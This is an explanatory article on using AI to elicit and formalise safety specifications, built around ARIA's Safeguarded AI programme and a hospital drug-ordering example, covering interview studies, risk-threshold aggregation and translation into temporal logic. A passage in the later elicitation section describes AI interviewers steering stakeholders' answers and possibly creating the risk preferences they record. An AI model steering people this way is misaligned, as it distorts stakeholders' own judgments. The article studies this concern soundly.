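# AI-assisted elicitation and formalisation of safety specifications from human stakeholders

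## What the problem is, and how ARIA tried to fund it

AI-assisted elicitation and formalisation of safety specifications is the use of AI to find out what people require of a system and to write those requirements in a mathematical language that a computer can check. The work draws on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, and on formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove properties of systems. It entered AI safety through proposals to let powerful AI act only within limits that it has been proven to respect. Somebody has to supply the statement to be proved. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, planned from 2024 to pay for machine learning that would help people do this. ARIA dropped that plan in November 2025 but kept parts of the problem in the rest of its programme.

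### A hospital that must almost never run out

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order a critical drug, and the staff ask that the hospital almost never run out. The request is easy to understand, but nobody can prove that an ordering system meets it. "Run out" could mean an empty pharmacy shelf, an empty ward cupboard or a patient who misses a dose. It is also unclear whether expired vials count as stock, or whether a substitute drug counts as supply.

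"Almost never" is even vaguer. Even if it means one in a thousand, that figure can be read in at least three ways. As a chance per year, it allows one year with a shortage in every thousand. As a chance per day, it allows a 31% chance of at least one shortage each year, if days are independent. As a share of time, it allows the hospital to be without the drug for almost nine hours every year.

A formal specification is a statement of required behaviour in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so that a machine can check it. One candidate for the hospital is:

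P(at some moment in the next 365 days, a patient needs a dose and the hospital has no usable dose) ≤ 0.001

The 0.001 is the risk threshold, the highest probability of a defined harm that stakeholders accept over a stated period. Stakeholders are all those whose needs or exposure to harm the specification should reflect, here the pharmacists, doctors, regulators and patients. The probability on the left is undefined without a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. The hospital's world model would cover patient arrivals, delivery times and shelf life. A trace here is one possible year of stock levels and patient needs. Each trace either contains a shortage or does not, and the world model determines how likely a shortage is. Engineers usually write conditions on traces in a temporal logic, a formal language for saying what must hold always, eventually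 or within a time limit.

Verification means checking that a system satisfies its specification, while validation means checking that the specification expresses what the stakeholders meant. If the formula counts expired vials as usable, the ordering system can pass verification and still leave patients without usable vials.

Turning the staff's request into a specification worth proving takes three steps. Elicitation is getting people to state their requirements, assumptions and acceptable risks, including those they have never put into words. Formalisation is translating those statements from plain language into a formal language, called autoformalisation when a machine does it. Validation is checking that the formal specification matches what people meant, and it often sends them back to elicitation. For example, a pharmacist who sees a trace in which the only remaining vials expired yesterday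 will realise that nobody mentioned expiry dates.

### What a proof has to connect

In the 1990s, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the classical account of how these pieces fit together. Their framework reached its mature form in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". In its vocabulary, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces, the environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer system that engineers will build and connect to it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment. A specification, in Jackson's sense, is a restricted kind of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment.

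The rule that joins them appears in Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Domain knowledge D and specification S must together imply the requirement R:

D, S ⊢ R

In the hospital, let R be "the stock of usable vials never reaches zero", and let S be "whenever the recorded stock falls to 60 vials, immediately order 200 more". S alone does not imply R, because the computer can place an order but cannot ensure that it arrives. Let D be the assumptions that the hospital uses at most 10 vials in any 24 hours, the supplier delivers within five days, and the recorded stock matches what is in the refrigerator. S and D together imply R, because the hospital uses at most 50 vials while the order is on its way, so at least 10 remain.

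Weakening one assumption changes the result a great deal, even with the same ordering rule. Suppose each delivery has a 1% chance of being late. At full use the hospital places about eighteen orders a year, so the proof shows only that the yearly chance of running out is at most about 18%, a bound far above the 0.1% threshold. To prove that the threshold is met, the hospital would need a bigger reserve, a better supplier or a more detailed model of how late the late deliveries are.

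The formula covers only the implication. It does not establish that D is true of this hospital or that R is what the patients need, and it cannot settle what the formal terms refer to. Zave and Jackson used "designations" for this last task, which are informal descriptions that tie a basic term such as "usable vial" to something in the world. Only people who know the hospital can tell whether a designation is right.

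ARIA's scheme has the same structure under different names. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that a specification limited to an AI system's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties but no physical kind of safety, which requires a model of the surroundings and a condition on what happens there. ARIA's world model therefore corresponds to Zave and Jackson's domain knowledge, its AI controller to their machine, and its specification, which concerns harm in the environment, to their requirement. From here on, "specification" has ARIA's meaning. The proof takes the form of a certificate, evidence that a much simpler program can check. On the page about its theory teams, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes certificates as arguments that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification", which nearly paraphrases the 1997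 rule.

Dalrymple's version goes further in three respects. It uses bounds on probabilities, allows for uncertainties to which nobody can honestly assign a probability, and allows comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This would change the hospital's specification. If a factory fire would have emptied the shelves under any ordering policy, the shortage counts against the AI under the specification above but not under this one. The hospital's stakeholders should decide which to adopt.

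### Who was to do what

The £59 million programme, also called Safeguarded AI, had three technical areas, or TAs. TA1 was to build the languages, software and procedures for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. TA2, "Machine Learning", was to supply the AI. TA3 was to try the results in applications such as electricity grids and supply chains. (Since May 2026 ARIA has used "TA2" for applications; the machine-learning area is called the original TA2 here.)

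The first of the original TA2's four objectives, objective (a), bears directly on specifications. Dalrymple wanted developers to fine-tune existing models to convert human language into a formal language "and vice versa", and to help scientists and engineers describe the operating environment and the specifications. The suggested tasks included extracting data from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extracting mathematical models from scientific papers, and holding structured discussions about parts of a model, similar to code review. Translating back into plain language matters for validation because a pharmacist who cannot read the formula may still spot an error in a faithful paraphrase. The other three objectives were reasoning coherently over the world model, verifying safety, and training controllers that could pass verification.

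TA2 always shared the work of elicitation with other parts of the programme. Dalrymple gave TA1.3, which covered human-computer interfaces, the task of "eliciting formal explainable goals from stakeholders", and asked TA1.4, sociotechnical integration, to design processes by which diverse groups could decide together on acceptable risks. The sociotechnical work was part of TA2 in the first version of the thesis, dated February 2024. Dalrymple moved it to TA1 in the revision, judging it part of the scaffolding that any successful application would need.

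ARIA funded these jobs separately. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its February call for TA1.2 (the software backend) and TA1.3, offered £14.2 million for three to six teams. The first example it gave of an interface to build was one for eliciting safety specifications from diverse stakeholders. The notice for TA1.4 on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, offered £3.4 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of grant-holders, six teams received TA1.4 funding, including groups working on voting-style aggregation of safety preferences and on public deliberation. TA3 teams were to gather requirements by hand before any of the tools existed.

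The areas still depended on one another. Under ARIA's plan, TA1.3 would build the interfaces experts would use to work with AI assistants, and TA2 would build the assistants. The TA2 organisation was also due to approve the first requirements documents for the backend and the interfaces in May 2026, and to take over maintenance of the code for both in 2027. Cancelling TA2 therefore removed both the planned developer of the assistants and the planned recipient of the code.

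### The £18 million that moved

In August 2024, ARIA began looking for someone to run the original TA2. Its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) described a single UK-based non-profit with strong security and a board bound to the public interest. By then, objective (a) was to "increasingly assist and automate" the formal representation of human knowledge.

The Phase 1 call followed on 2 April 2025. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a total of £1 million to as many as five teams, each of which would spend three and a half months preparing a full proposal. One proposal would then win £18 million, though ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. It also asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do on each objective, and to predict how those results would change over two years, counting general progress in AI as well as their own work. The answers would show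 how much a dedicated effort was likely to add.

A few teams received Phase 1 grants. The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) of 25 June, confirmed the single £18 million award and set a deadline of 1 October. It required at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. Applicants were to hear the outcome in mid-November.

On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it had abandoned the selection. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that the process would more likely than not end with no winner. A dedicated machine-learning team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, had exceeded Dalrymple's expectations throughout the previous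 year, as had measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop, Dalrymple agreed.

In 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and ARIA dropped the planned second round of applications in physical settings in favour of cybersecurity. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. One of these, by the start-up HASH, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains, a problem close to the hospital's.

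In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million to TA1, now called "Tooling", citing the pace of frontier AI. Two parts of TA1 still covered elicitation. TA1.3 was to help stakeholders articulate their goals and assumptions, even when the knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties", and TA1.4 was to work on gathering and combining preferences about risk. None of the £18 million was set aside specifically for elicitation.

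### Where trust goes when proofs become cheap

Ammann's thesis also gives a reason why specifications should matter more as AI improves. A small, trusted program can check a proof regardless of who or what found it, so even an untrustworthy AI can do the searching, the step that has made formal verification so laborious. In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA put the work of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one verification language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

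The checker cannot confirm that the statement being proved is the right one, or that the assumptions behind it are true. As verification scales up, in Ammann's words, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people have to understand and audit those. If an AI can prove a thousand properties of the hospital's ordering system overnight, the pharmacist still has to work out whether they are the right properties and whether the supplier really delivers in five days.

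I̶n̶ software this is already a practical concern.

ARIA acknowledged in the cybersecurity call that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attack paths. It is paying an independent team to attack each verified system, and it considers infrastructure operators' operational knowledge essential to getting specifications right. Ammann told prospective applicants in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". ARIA chose to concentrate on attacks that arrive as bits through a wire, partly because one can in principle describe that attack surface completely. This makes software an easier case than a hospital, whose patients and suppliers nobody can describe completely.

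Dalrymple's reason for cancelling TA2 is strongest for proof search. The benchmark results bear out the forecast, and they came from models with no special training for the programme. But every task in that benchmark began with a finished specification, so the results provide little evidence about how to obtain specifications. METR's measurements, the other evidence Dalrymple cited, concern software tasks.

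The forecast is still plausible for formalisation. General models tend to get better at translating between English and logic as they improve, and software can reject badly formed formulas, though not well-formed ones that are wrong.

A general-purpose model can interview a pharmacist, notice that expiry dates have not come up and suggest awkward cases, and it will probably get better at this without ARIA's help. But it cannot learn from its training data how much risk this hospital's patients will accept, because they may never have considered the question. Being good at interviewing also does not give it the authority to decide between a patient who wants a larger reserve and a finance director who does not want to pay for it. Dalrymple's statement that "many" of the capabilities would arrive by default allows for these limits, and ARIA's decision to keep TA1.3 and TA1.4 is consistent with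 them.

The cancellation left no team in the programme with the specific job of training models to draw out and translate requirements, so the interface builders must rely on general-purpose models. This is reasonable if those models ask good questions and translate the answers faithfully, but they may instead produce plausible formulas that the pharmacist approves without understanding.

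## Drawing out requirements and acceptable risk levels from people

### Why people cannot dictate a specification

An experienced pharmacist cannot recite everything they know about drug shortages on request. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that the pharmacist acts on it without being able to put it into words. People also leave out exceptions that seem too rare or too obvious to mention, such as the neighbouring hospital that lends vials over a bank holiday. They also use the same word for different things. The pharmacist may use "in stock" to mean vials on the shelf, while the finance director uses it to mean vials the hospital has paid for.

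HASH, a start-up that ARIA funds to work on pharmaceutical supply chains, has run into all of these problems. According to ARIA, the company's SAILS project team (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) interviewed more than 80 biopharmaceutical supply-chain professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the company's leaders, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says that a supply chain that looks like ten steps may actually have 50 steps, 20 branches and several escalation policies. Company data often omit the decisions that shape how the system works, so the team cannot build a realistic simulation without the experts. Chief technology officer Ciaran Morinan adds that people can take a while to discover that they mean different things by "model" or "specification".

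HASH also leads TA1.3, the interfaces part of ARIA's programme. Its UHURA project aims to let experts with no mathematical training work with formal models, and to show each user a suitable level of detail. Some of the company's software is already available. HASH describes Petrinaut as a browser-based editor for Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run side by side and wait for one another) and SemType as an open registry of defined terms that people and AI agents can share.

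HASH has published descriptions and software, but no measurements of how well they work. For example, it has not reported whether experts using UHURA mention more exceptions, or make fewer errors, than experts answering an ordinary questionnaire. Vilkinsons argues that 99% accuracy is not good enough when a hospital could run out of a drug. Missing requirements can cause such a shortage, just as wrong deliveries can.

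Another approach to tacit knowledge is to study what experts do. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with maths tutoring. They showed GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, how novice and expert tutors had responded to pupils' mistakes, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Groups of about 90 novices then read different guidance and wrote their own replies. Novices given the guidance drawn from expert behaviour scored closer to the experts than novices given a three-step method that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

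A hospital could likewise give a model several years of the pharmacist's orders. Somebody would have to check what the model infers from them, because the orders reflect bad habits as well as good judgement. A hospital that has never had a serious shortage also has no record of how its pharmacist would handle one.

### How an AI-led interview proceeds

Most AI tools for elicitation rely on asking questions. With the hospital's pharmacist, an interview might go as follows.

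The AI starts with a broad question, asking the pharmacist what happened the last time the drug ran low. The pharmacist replies that the day shift borrowed some from a ward and nobody missed a dose.

Next, the AI looks for anything missing or unclear. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) sorts the follow-up questions from 14 interviews into seven types. Some ask for more about what the person just said, some raise a related matter the person left out, and others clear up a vague word. For 98% of the questions, the last four turns of conversation gave enough context. Here "borrowed" is vague because the pharmacist has not said which ward vials the pharmacy may take.

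The AI can also work from a checklist. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built an interviewer called OntoAgent. It reads existing requirements documents and arranges their topics in a tree, from broad aspects down to single details. Before each question, it re-ranks the details not yet covered and drops branches the stakeholder considers irrelevant. For a drug-ordering system, the tree might include storage temperature even if a pharmacist has not mentioned it.

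The follow-up question should draw out an answer without suggesting one. In *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026) instructed their model to keep its questions open-ended, non-leading and under 20 words. "What do you check before you count a vial as available?" fits those rules, and it brings out the conditions that the vial must be in date and must have stayed cold. "Should the system ignore ward stock?" breaks them because it suggests its own answer.

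The AI then sums up that a usable vial is in date, has stayed cold, and is either in the pharmacy or on a ward. The pharmacist corrects this, because wards keep some vials that only named patients may have. The corrected definition goes forward to formalisation.

If an interview ends without a summary, the interviewee loses this chance to make corrections. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025, *LLMREI*) found that their AI interviewer summarised more consistently when instructed to in its prompt. When interviewees said they were short of time, it tended to end the conversation quickly and could leave out the summary.

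### What the interview studies measured

Korn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the interviewer in 33 interviews. The stakeholders were mostly computer science students, who read a description of a hair salon or a ski resort and then played the client. With a three-sentence prompt, GPT-4o fully drew out 61% of the requirements on the researchers' list and partly drew out another 13%. It made about as many interviewing mistakes as student interviewers who had received some training.

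Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure in *ReqElicitGym*, using simulated stakeholders. They took 101 website projects, removed details from each description, and had an AI play a client who revealed a detail only when asked a relevant question. The best of seven models recovered 32% of the hidden details. GPT-5.2 recovered 13%, although it almost always used all 20 turns. OntoAgent's checklist later improved recovery on the same scenarios by up to 33% over earlier methods, and newer models may do better still.

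The two recovery rates are not directly comparable. Korn's students had just read their requirements, whereas the simulated client's hidden details are closer to what a pharmacist forgets to mention. Even so, the simulated client could state each detail once asked the right question, which people often cannot do with tacit knowledge.

Shen and colleagues interviewed people about how they find flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. GPT-4o wrote follow-up questions only after the interviews, and online raters compared them with human ones. Without special guidance, the two sets scored about the same. When GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote a question to avoid a named interviewing mistake, raters preferred GPT-4o's in 87 of 128 pairs. Nobody answered these questions, so the experiment does not show how much information they would have drawn out.

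Singhal and colleagues tested AI assistance in live interviews with regular users of consumer apps. In 21 pairs, an untrained interviewer used an AI that drafted the script, tracked which topics had come up and suggested follow-up questions. In another 22, the interviewer had classroom training and no AI. The AI-assisted interviewers asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions per topic (3.43 against 1.15) but covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5). The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the AI may not explain the whole difference. The narrower coverage would still be a problem for a hospital, because an interviewer who spends the hour on deliveries may never ask about refrigeration.

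People seem willing to talk to an AI. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with a human or an AI interviewer. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though their sample was too small to rule out a substantial one. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that, of 66 people an AI had interviewed, 38% leaned towards a human interviewer, 20% leaned towards an AI, and the rest chose the midpoint. Some complained of generic or repetitive questions.

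Korn and colleagues think AI interviewers are most useful for early interviews with many stakeholders, which human analysts can then follow up. In a hospital, for example, an AI could interview every nurse, and an analyst could spend an afternoon with the pharmacist.

### How much risk is acceptable

The requirements studies above dealt with the features of apps, websites and booking systems. None included questions about how much risk people would accept, which the hospital's patients may never have considered.

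A usable threshold needs a defined harm, a period, a probability and a baseline. The hospital's formula already contains the first three, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year. The baseline is the risk without the new system. If the hospital now runs out once every 20 years, the limit is a fiftyfold improvement. If it runs out once every 5,000 years, the same limit permits a fivefold increase in risk.

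People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) described the risk of dying in a car either per trip (about 1 in 3.5 million) or over a lifetime of driving (about 1 in 100). People who saw the lifetime figure were more favourable to seat belts. *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982) asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In one version, 18% chose radiation when shown the chances of surviving, and 44% when shown the chances of dying.

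The hospital's threshold can cause the same confusion. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 365,000 per day and about 1 in 100 per decade. Across 1,000 such hospitals, it means an average of one shortage a year. A patient might accept the risk when it is stated per day but reject it when it is stated for all 1,000 hospitals. An interviewer can ask about the risk in several of these forms, show people where their answers conflict, and let them decide which answer to keep.

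A single probability also doesn't distinguish a shortage that harms one patient from one that harms ten. In its call for TA1.4, the sociotechnical part of the programme, ARIA asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. Such a curve sets the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. The hospital's curve might allow one shortage every 1,000 years that kills at least one patient, and one every 100,000 years that kills at least ten.

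### When stakeholders disagree

Suppose that careful questioning leaves three stakeholders with different limits on the yearly risk of a shortage. The finance director accepts 1 in 100, the pharmacist 1 in 1,000, and a patient representative 1 in 10,000. Three simple rules for combining their answers give very different thresholds:

| Rule | Yearly threshold | About one shortage in | Who accepts this much risk |
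|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest value | 0.0001 | 10,000 years | All three |
| Median | 0.001 | 1,000 years | Pharmacist and finance director |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0037 | 270 years | Finance director only |

The mean allows 37 times as much risk as the strictest value, and two of the three people find that level unacceptable. The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the finance director claims to accept 1 in 10, it rises to 0.034, while the median and the strictest value stay the same. But if the hospital uses the strictest value, a single person who demands one in a billion could commit it to a reserve it cannot afford.

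Choosing a rule for combining stakeholders' answers is a decision about safety, even when a developer simply has the software average them. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that social choice theory, the mathematics of turning individual preferences into collective decisions, makes the assumptions behind such rules explicit.

ARIA's call proposed two ways to deal with disagreement. One is facilitated deliberation, in which people discuss specifications and risks and may change their minds. The other is quantitative bargaining, which uses formal rules to handle differences that discussion cannot resolve.

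An ARIA-funded project on the bargaining route produced Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which sets out rules for deciding which options a group consents to. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. A majority rule keeps every option that at least half the group accepts, but it ignores how strongly the others object. Under a rule called the approval-weighted veto core, a group of objectors can block an option if

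objectors ÷ approvers > 1 − (share of all options that every objector prefers to it)

Suppose the hospital must choose between a large, a medium and a small reserve. The patient representative accepts only the large one and ranks the small one last. The pharmacist prefers the medium reserve, also accepts the large one, and rejects the small one. The finance director prefers the small reserve, also accepts the medium one, and rejects the large one. The large and medium reserves are each accepted by two of the three people, so both pass a majority vote.

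The veto rule gives a narrower result, leaving only the medium reserve. The finance director is alone in rejecting the large reserve but prefers both alternatives to it. Since 1/2 is greater than 1 − 2/3, this objection blocks it. The patient representative is alone in rejecting the medium reserve and prefers only one alternative. Since 1/2 is less than 1 − 1/3, the medium reserve survives. The pharmacist and the patient representative together block the small reserve. The result is a compromise, but it relies on the finance director's veto of the safest option, because a rule that protects minorities also protects those that want less safety.

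Dong and colleagues tried their rules on five datasets, including 60 cases built from a survey of 301 people about priorities for kidney transplants. In 37 of those cases, the majority rule kept an option that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power. The approval-weighted rule never did. The researchers assumed that people report their preferences honestly, which is a strong assumption when a budget is at stake.

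For the deliberative route, ARIA funds Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure, a project led by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation to design public processes for defining formal safety specifications. The main experimental evidence on AI mediation comes from a separate study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), with more than 5,000 participants in the UK. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, a language model drafted a group statement, and the model revised the draft after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

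These groups were looking for wording they could all endorse. The hospital's stakeholders could easily agree that "shortages should be extremely rare" and still have in mind three thresholds a hundredfold apart.

### Whether the AI steers the answer

An AI that helps people express themselves can also influence what they express. Korn and colleagues observed mild cases of this. Their AI suggested features such as loyalty programmes, and its suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the conversation. When a participant could not describe how a customer would make a booking, the AI wrote out a procedure.

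An AI's suggestions about acceptable risk are more troubling than its suggestions about vials, which a pharmacist can check by looking in the refrigerator. If the AI asks a patient whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable, it may create the preference that it then records, and the patient has nothing to check the suggestion against.

One reply is that human interviewers lead people too, and developers can at least control an AI's instructions. With a longer prompt full of interviewing guidance, Korn's AI introduced new ideas in 10% of its questions, down from 15%. But its questions also became more generic, and new ideas sometimes remind people of exceptions they had forgotten.

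A hospital can measure how much the AI's questions steer patients' answers. It can randomly assign similar patients to AI interviews with different wordings or opening figures, then compare the resulting risk thresholds. If the thresholds differ widely between versions, they reflect the questions more than the patients' own views.

People can also insist on knowing how the AI is questioning them. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that most participants in an October 2024 public forum on AI agents valued transparency and consent. Somebody has to enforce such conditions, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-enabled deliberation. Without outside oversight, the hospital that pays for the reserve would also write the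 questions about how large the reserve should be.

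## Translating plain-language requirements into formal logic

### From one sentence to two formulas

Suppose the hospital interviews end with this requirement: "When the drug runs low, the system must reorder within a day, and we must almost never run out." The stakeholders have agreed that "almost never" means a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 per year. Translating the requirement into logic takes four steps, whether an engineer or a language model does it.

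The translator first splits the sentence into individual requirements, because they may need different kinds of formula. This sentence contains an ordering rule (whenever stock is low, an order follows within 24 hours) and a risk limit (the chance of a stock-out within a year is at most 1 in 1,000).

Next, the translator names the conditions that a computer can observe, each of them either true or false at any moment:

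- *low*: the hospital has 60 usable vials or fewer
- *order*: the system sends an order to the supplier
- *stockout*: a patient needs a dose and the hospital has no usable dose

The third step is to choose a logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what happens along a single trace. Its main operators are G ("globally", now and at every later moment), F ("eventually", now or at some later moment), X (at the next step) and U (until). In LTL the ordering rule becomes G(low → F order). But LTL has no clock, so a trace in which the order goes out three years later would satisfy this formula. Metric temporal logic adds time limits.

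The last step is to write the formula:

G(low → F≤24h order)

The arrow means "if … then", and F≤24h means "at some moment within the next 24 hours". If stock falls to 60 vials at 9 a.m. on Monday, an order at 8 a.m. on Tuesday satisfies the rule, but a first order at 10 a.m. that day breaks it.

The risk limit needs a different logic, because no single year can show whether a probability is low enough. In probabilistic temporal logic, the hospital's original formula becomes:

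P≤0.001[F≤365d stockout]

The part in brackets is true of every trace with a stock-out in the next 365 days, and P≤0.001 limits the total probability of those traces. The 365 days run from the moment the formula applies, so the hospital has to restate the limit to get the same protection in later years.

The ordering rule contains a mistake, although both formulas look right. Stock stays low until the delivery arrives, which can take five days, and G applies the rule at every moment of that wait. The system therefore has to send a new order at least every 24 hours, and the hospital may receive about five deliveries of 200 vials when the pharmacist wanted one. The engineer can fix this without changing the formula by redefining *low* as the moment when stock drops to 60, or *order* as "an order is on its way".

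### Templates and direct prompting

Researchers have automated the translation in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted English | A sentence that follows a template | Fixed rules turn each part into logic | Metric temporal logic |
| Direct prompting | Any sentence, plus a few worked examples | A language model writes the formula | A formula and an explanation |
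| Translation by fragments | Any sentence | A model pairs phrases with pieces of formula, and the user corrects the pairs | A formula and the list of pairs |
| Multi-stage pipeline | A description of a whole system | A model extracts requirements, drops those the world model cannot express and translates the rest | Questions about probabilities |
| Model with symbolic checks | A set of sentences | A model writes formulas, and software checks their grammar and looks for contradictions | A set of formulas, with any conflicts marked |
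| Independent translations | A policy and a statement about it | Several models translate the statement, and software compares the results | A verdict, or a warning that the translations differ |

NASA's tool FRET takes requirements written in a restricted English called FRETish, in which the ordering rule might read "When low, the ordering system shall within 24 hours satisfy order". FRET translates such sentences into metric temporal logic, which other software can then analyse (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*). Because the translation follows fixed rules, the same sentence always produces the same formula. But somebody has to learn the template and the assumptions behind it, then rewrite every requirement to fit.

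Newcomb and Ochoa instead gave language models the requirements as written. They chose 15 requirements from seven software documents and rated three of them easy, four medium, five hard and three very hard. Six models translated each requirement into LTL five times, in separate sessions, after seeing two worked examples. The researchers then judged all 450 formulas by hand, accepting any that captured the requirement's meaning.

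| Model | Correct on a single attempt | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 87% |

About a quarter of single attempts were wrong. Five attempts usually included a correct formula, but someone who understands temporal logic has to pick it out. Averaged over the models, single attempts succeeded 98% of the time on easy requirements, 64% on medium ones, 75% on hard ones and 66% on very hard ones.

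The difficulty ratings predicted failure poorly, largely because most attempts at two short requirements failed. One of them, rated medium, allows a manual override except under two named conditions. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". An if–then formula is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true whenever either condition holds, and it never forbids the override. In the same way, "if there is no recall, the system may use the second supplier" does not stop the system from using that supplier during a recall. Only 17% of attempts at the override requirement succeeded, and four of the six models failed all five times.

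The other requirement lets the person who started a call talk while everyone else can only listen. For this one, 27% of the formulas were correct, and many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. Omissions were the most common error overall, affecting 32 formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also reports that models sometimes leave out parts of a statement. It proposes generating many formulas and discarding those that fail an approximate test of whether they are equivalent to the sentence. In another 29 of Newcomb and Ochoa's formulas, the model defined a condition badly, the same problem as with *low* in the hospital's ordering rule.

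The ranking means little because the sample is small, with each requirement accounting for almost 7 percentage points of a model's score. Newer models have also appeared since. The test covered only LTL, which can't express the hospital's 24-hour clock or its risk limit.

### Adding corrections and checks

People can fix some of these mistakes if they can see how the model translated each phrase. In nl2spec, a tool from 2023, a user who saw "runs low" paired with "stock is zero" could correct that pair and leave the rest of the formula alone. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) recounts nl2spec's results on 36 difficult sentences. Codex, an early OpenAI model, translated 44% correctly by itself and 86% after users corrected its translations of individual phrases. Codex is long out of date, but the gap shows how much a person who knows the intended meaning can improve a translation.

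LTLGuard, which Andresel and colleagues built, translates plain-language requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL). It uses language models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which keeps confidential requirements on site. The tool gives the model similar translations as examples, steers its output towards valid LTL and checks the finished formulas for contradictions. On 70 test sentences, the best setup raised the strongest model's accuracy from 69% to 79% and the weakest model's from 7% to 40%.

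On nl2spec's 36 sentences, LTLGuard scored 75% when its stored examples included close matches to the test sentences, and 50% when they did not. Some of the errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and accepting these raised the lower score to 64%. One such sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually". A hospital might write "whenever the pharmacy and the ward are not stocked, the system orders more", which could mean that the system orders more when either is out of stock, or only when both are. The reading LTLGuard produced depended on which stored example it retrieved. Checking for contradictions does not resolve the ambiguity, because each reading is consistent by itself.

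*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that, unlike LTLGuard, handles probabilities. It produces queries for UPPAAL SMC, a program that simulates a system many times and estimates how often an event happens within a set time. The hospital could use such a query to estimate its yearly risk of a stock-out and compare the result with the limit of 0.001. About 3,000 simulated years without a stock-out would give 95% confidence that the risk is below that limit. This would be statistical evidence rather than the proof ARIA wants.

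Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage of the pipeline separately, on descriptions of three robot systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed 28 of 71 requirements when extracting them from the text, including limits on battery charge and human fatigue. It also added plausible requirements that the text did not contain. When sorting the requirements, it wrongly discarded three of the 52 that the world model could express. In the translation stage, 56 of 72 queries (78%) were judged correct, 31 of them by a language model.

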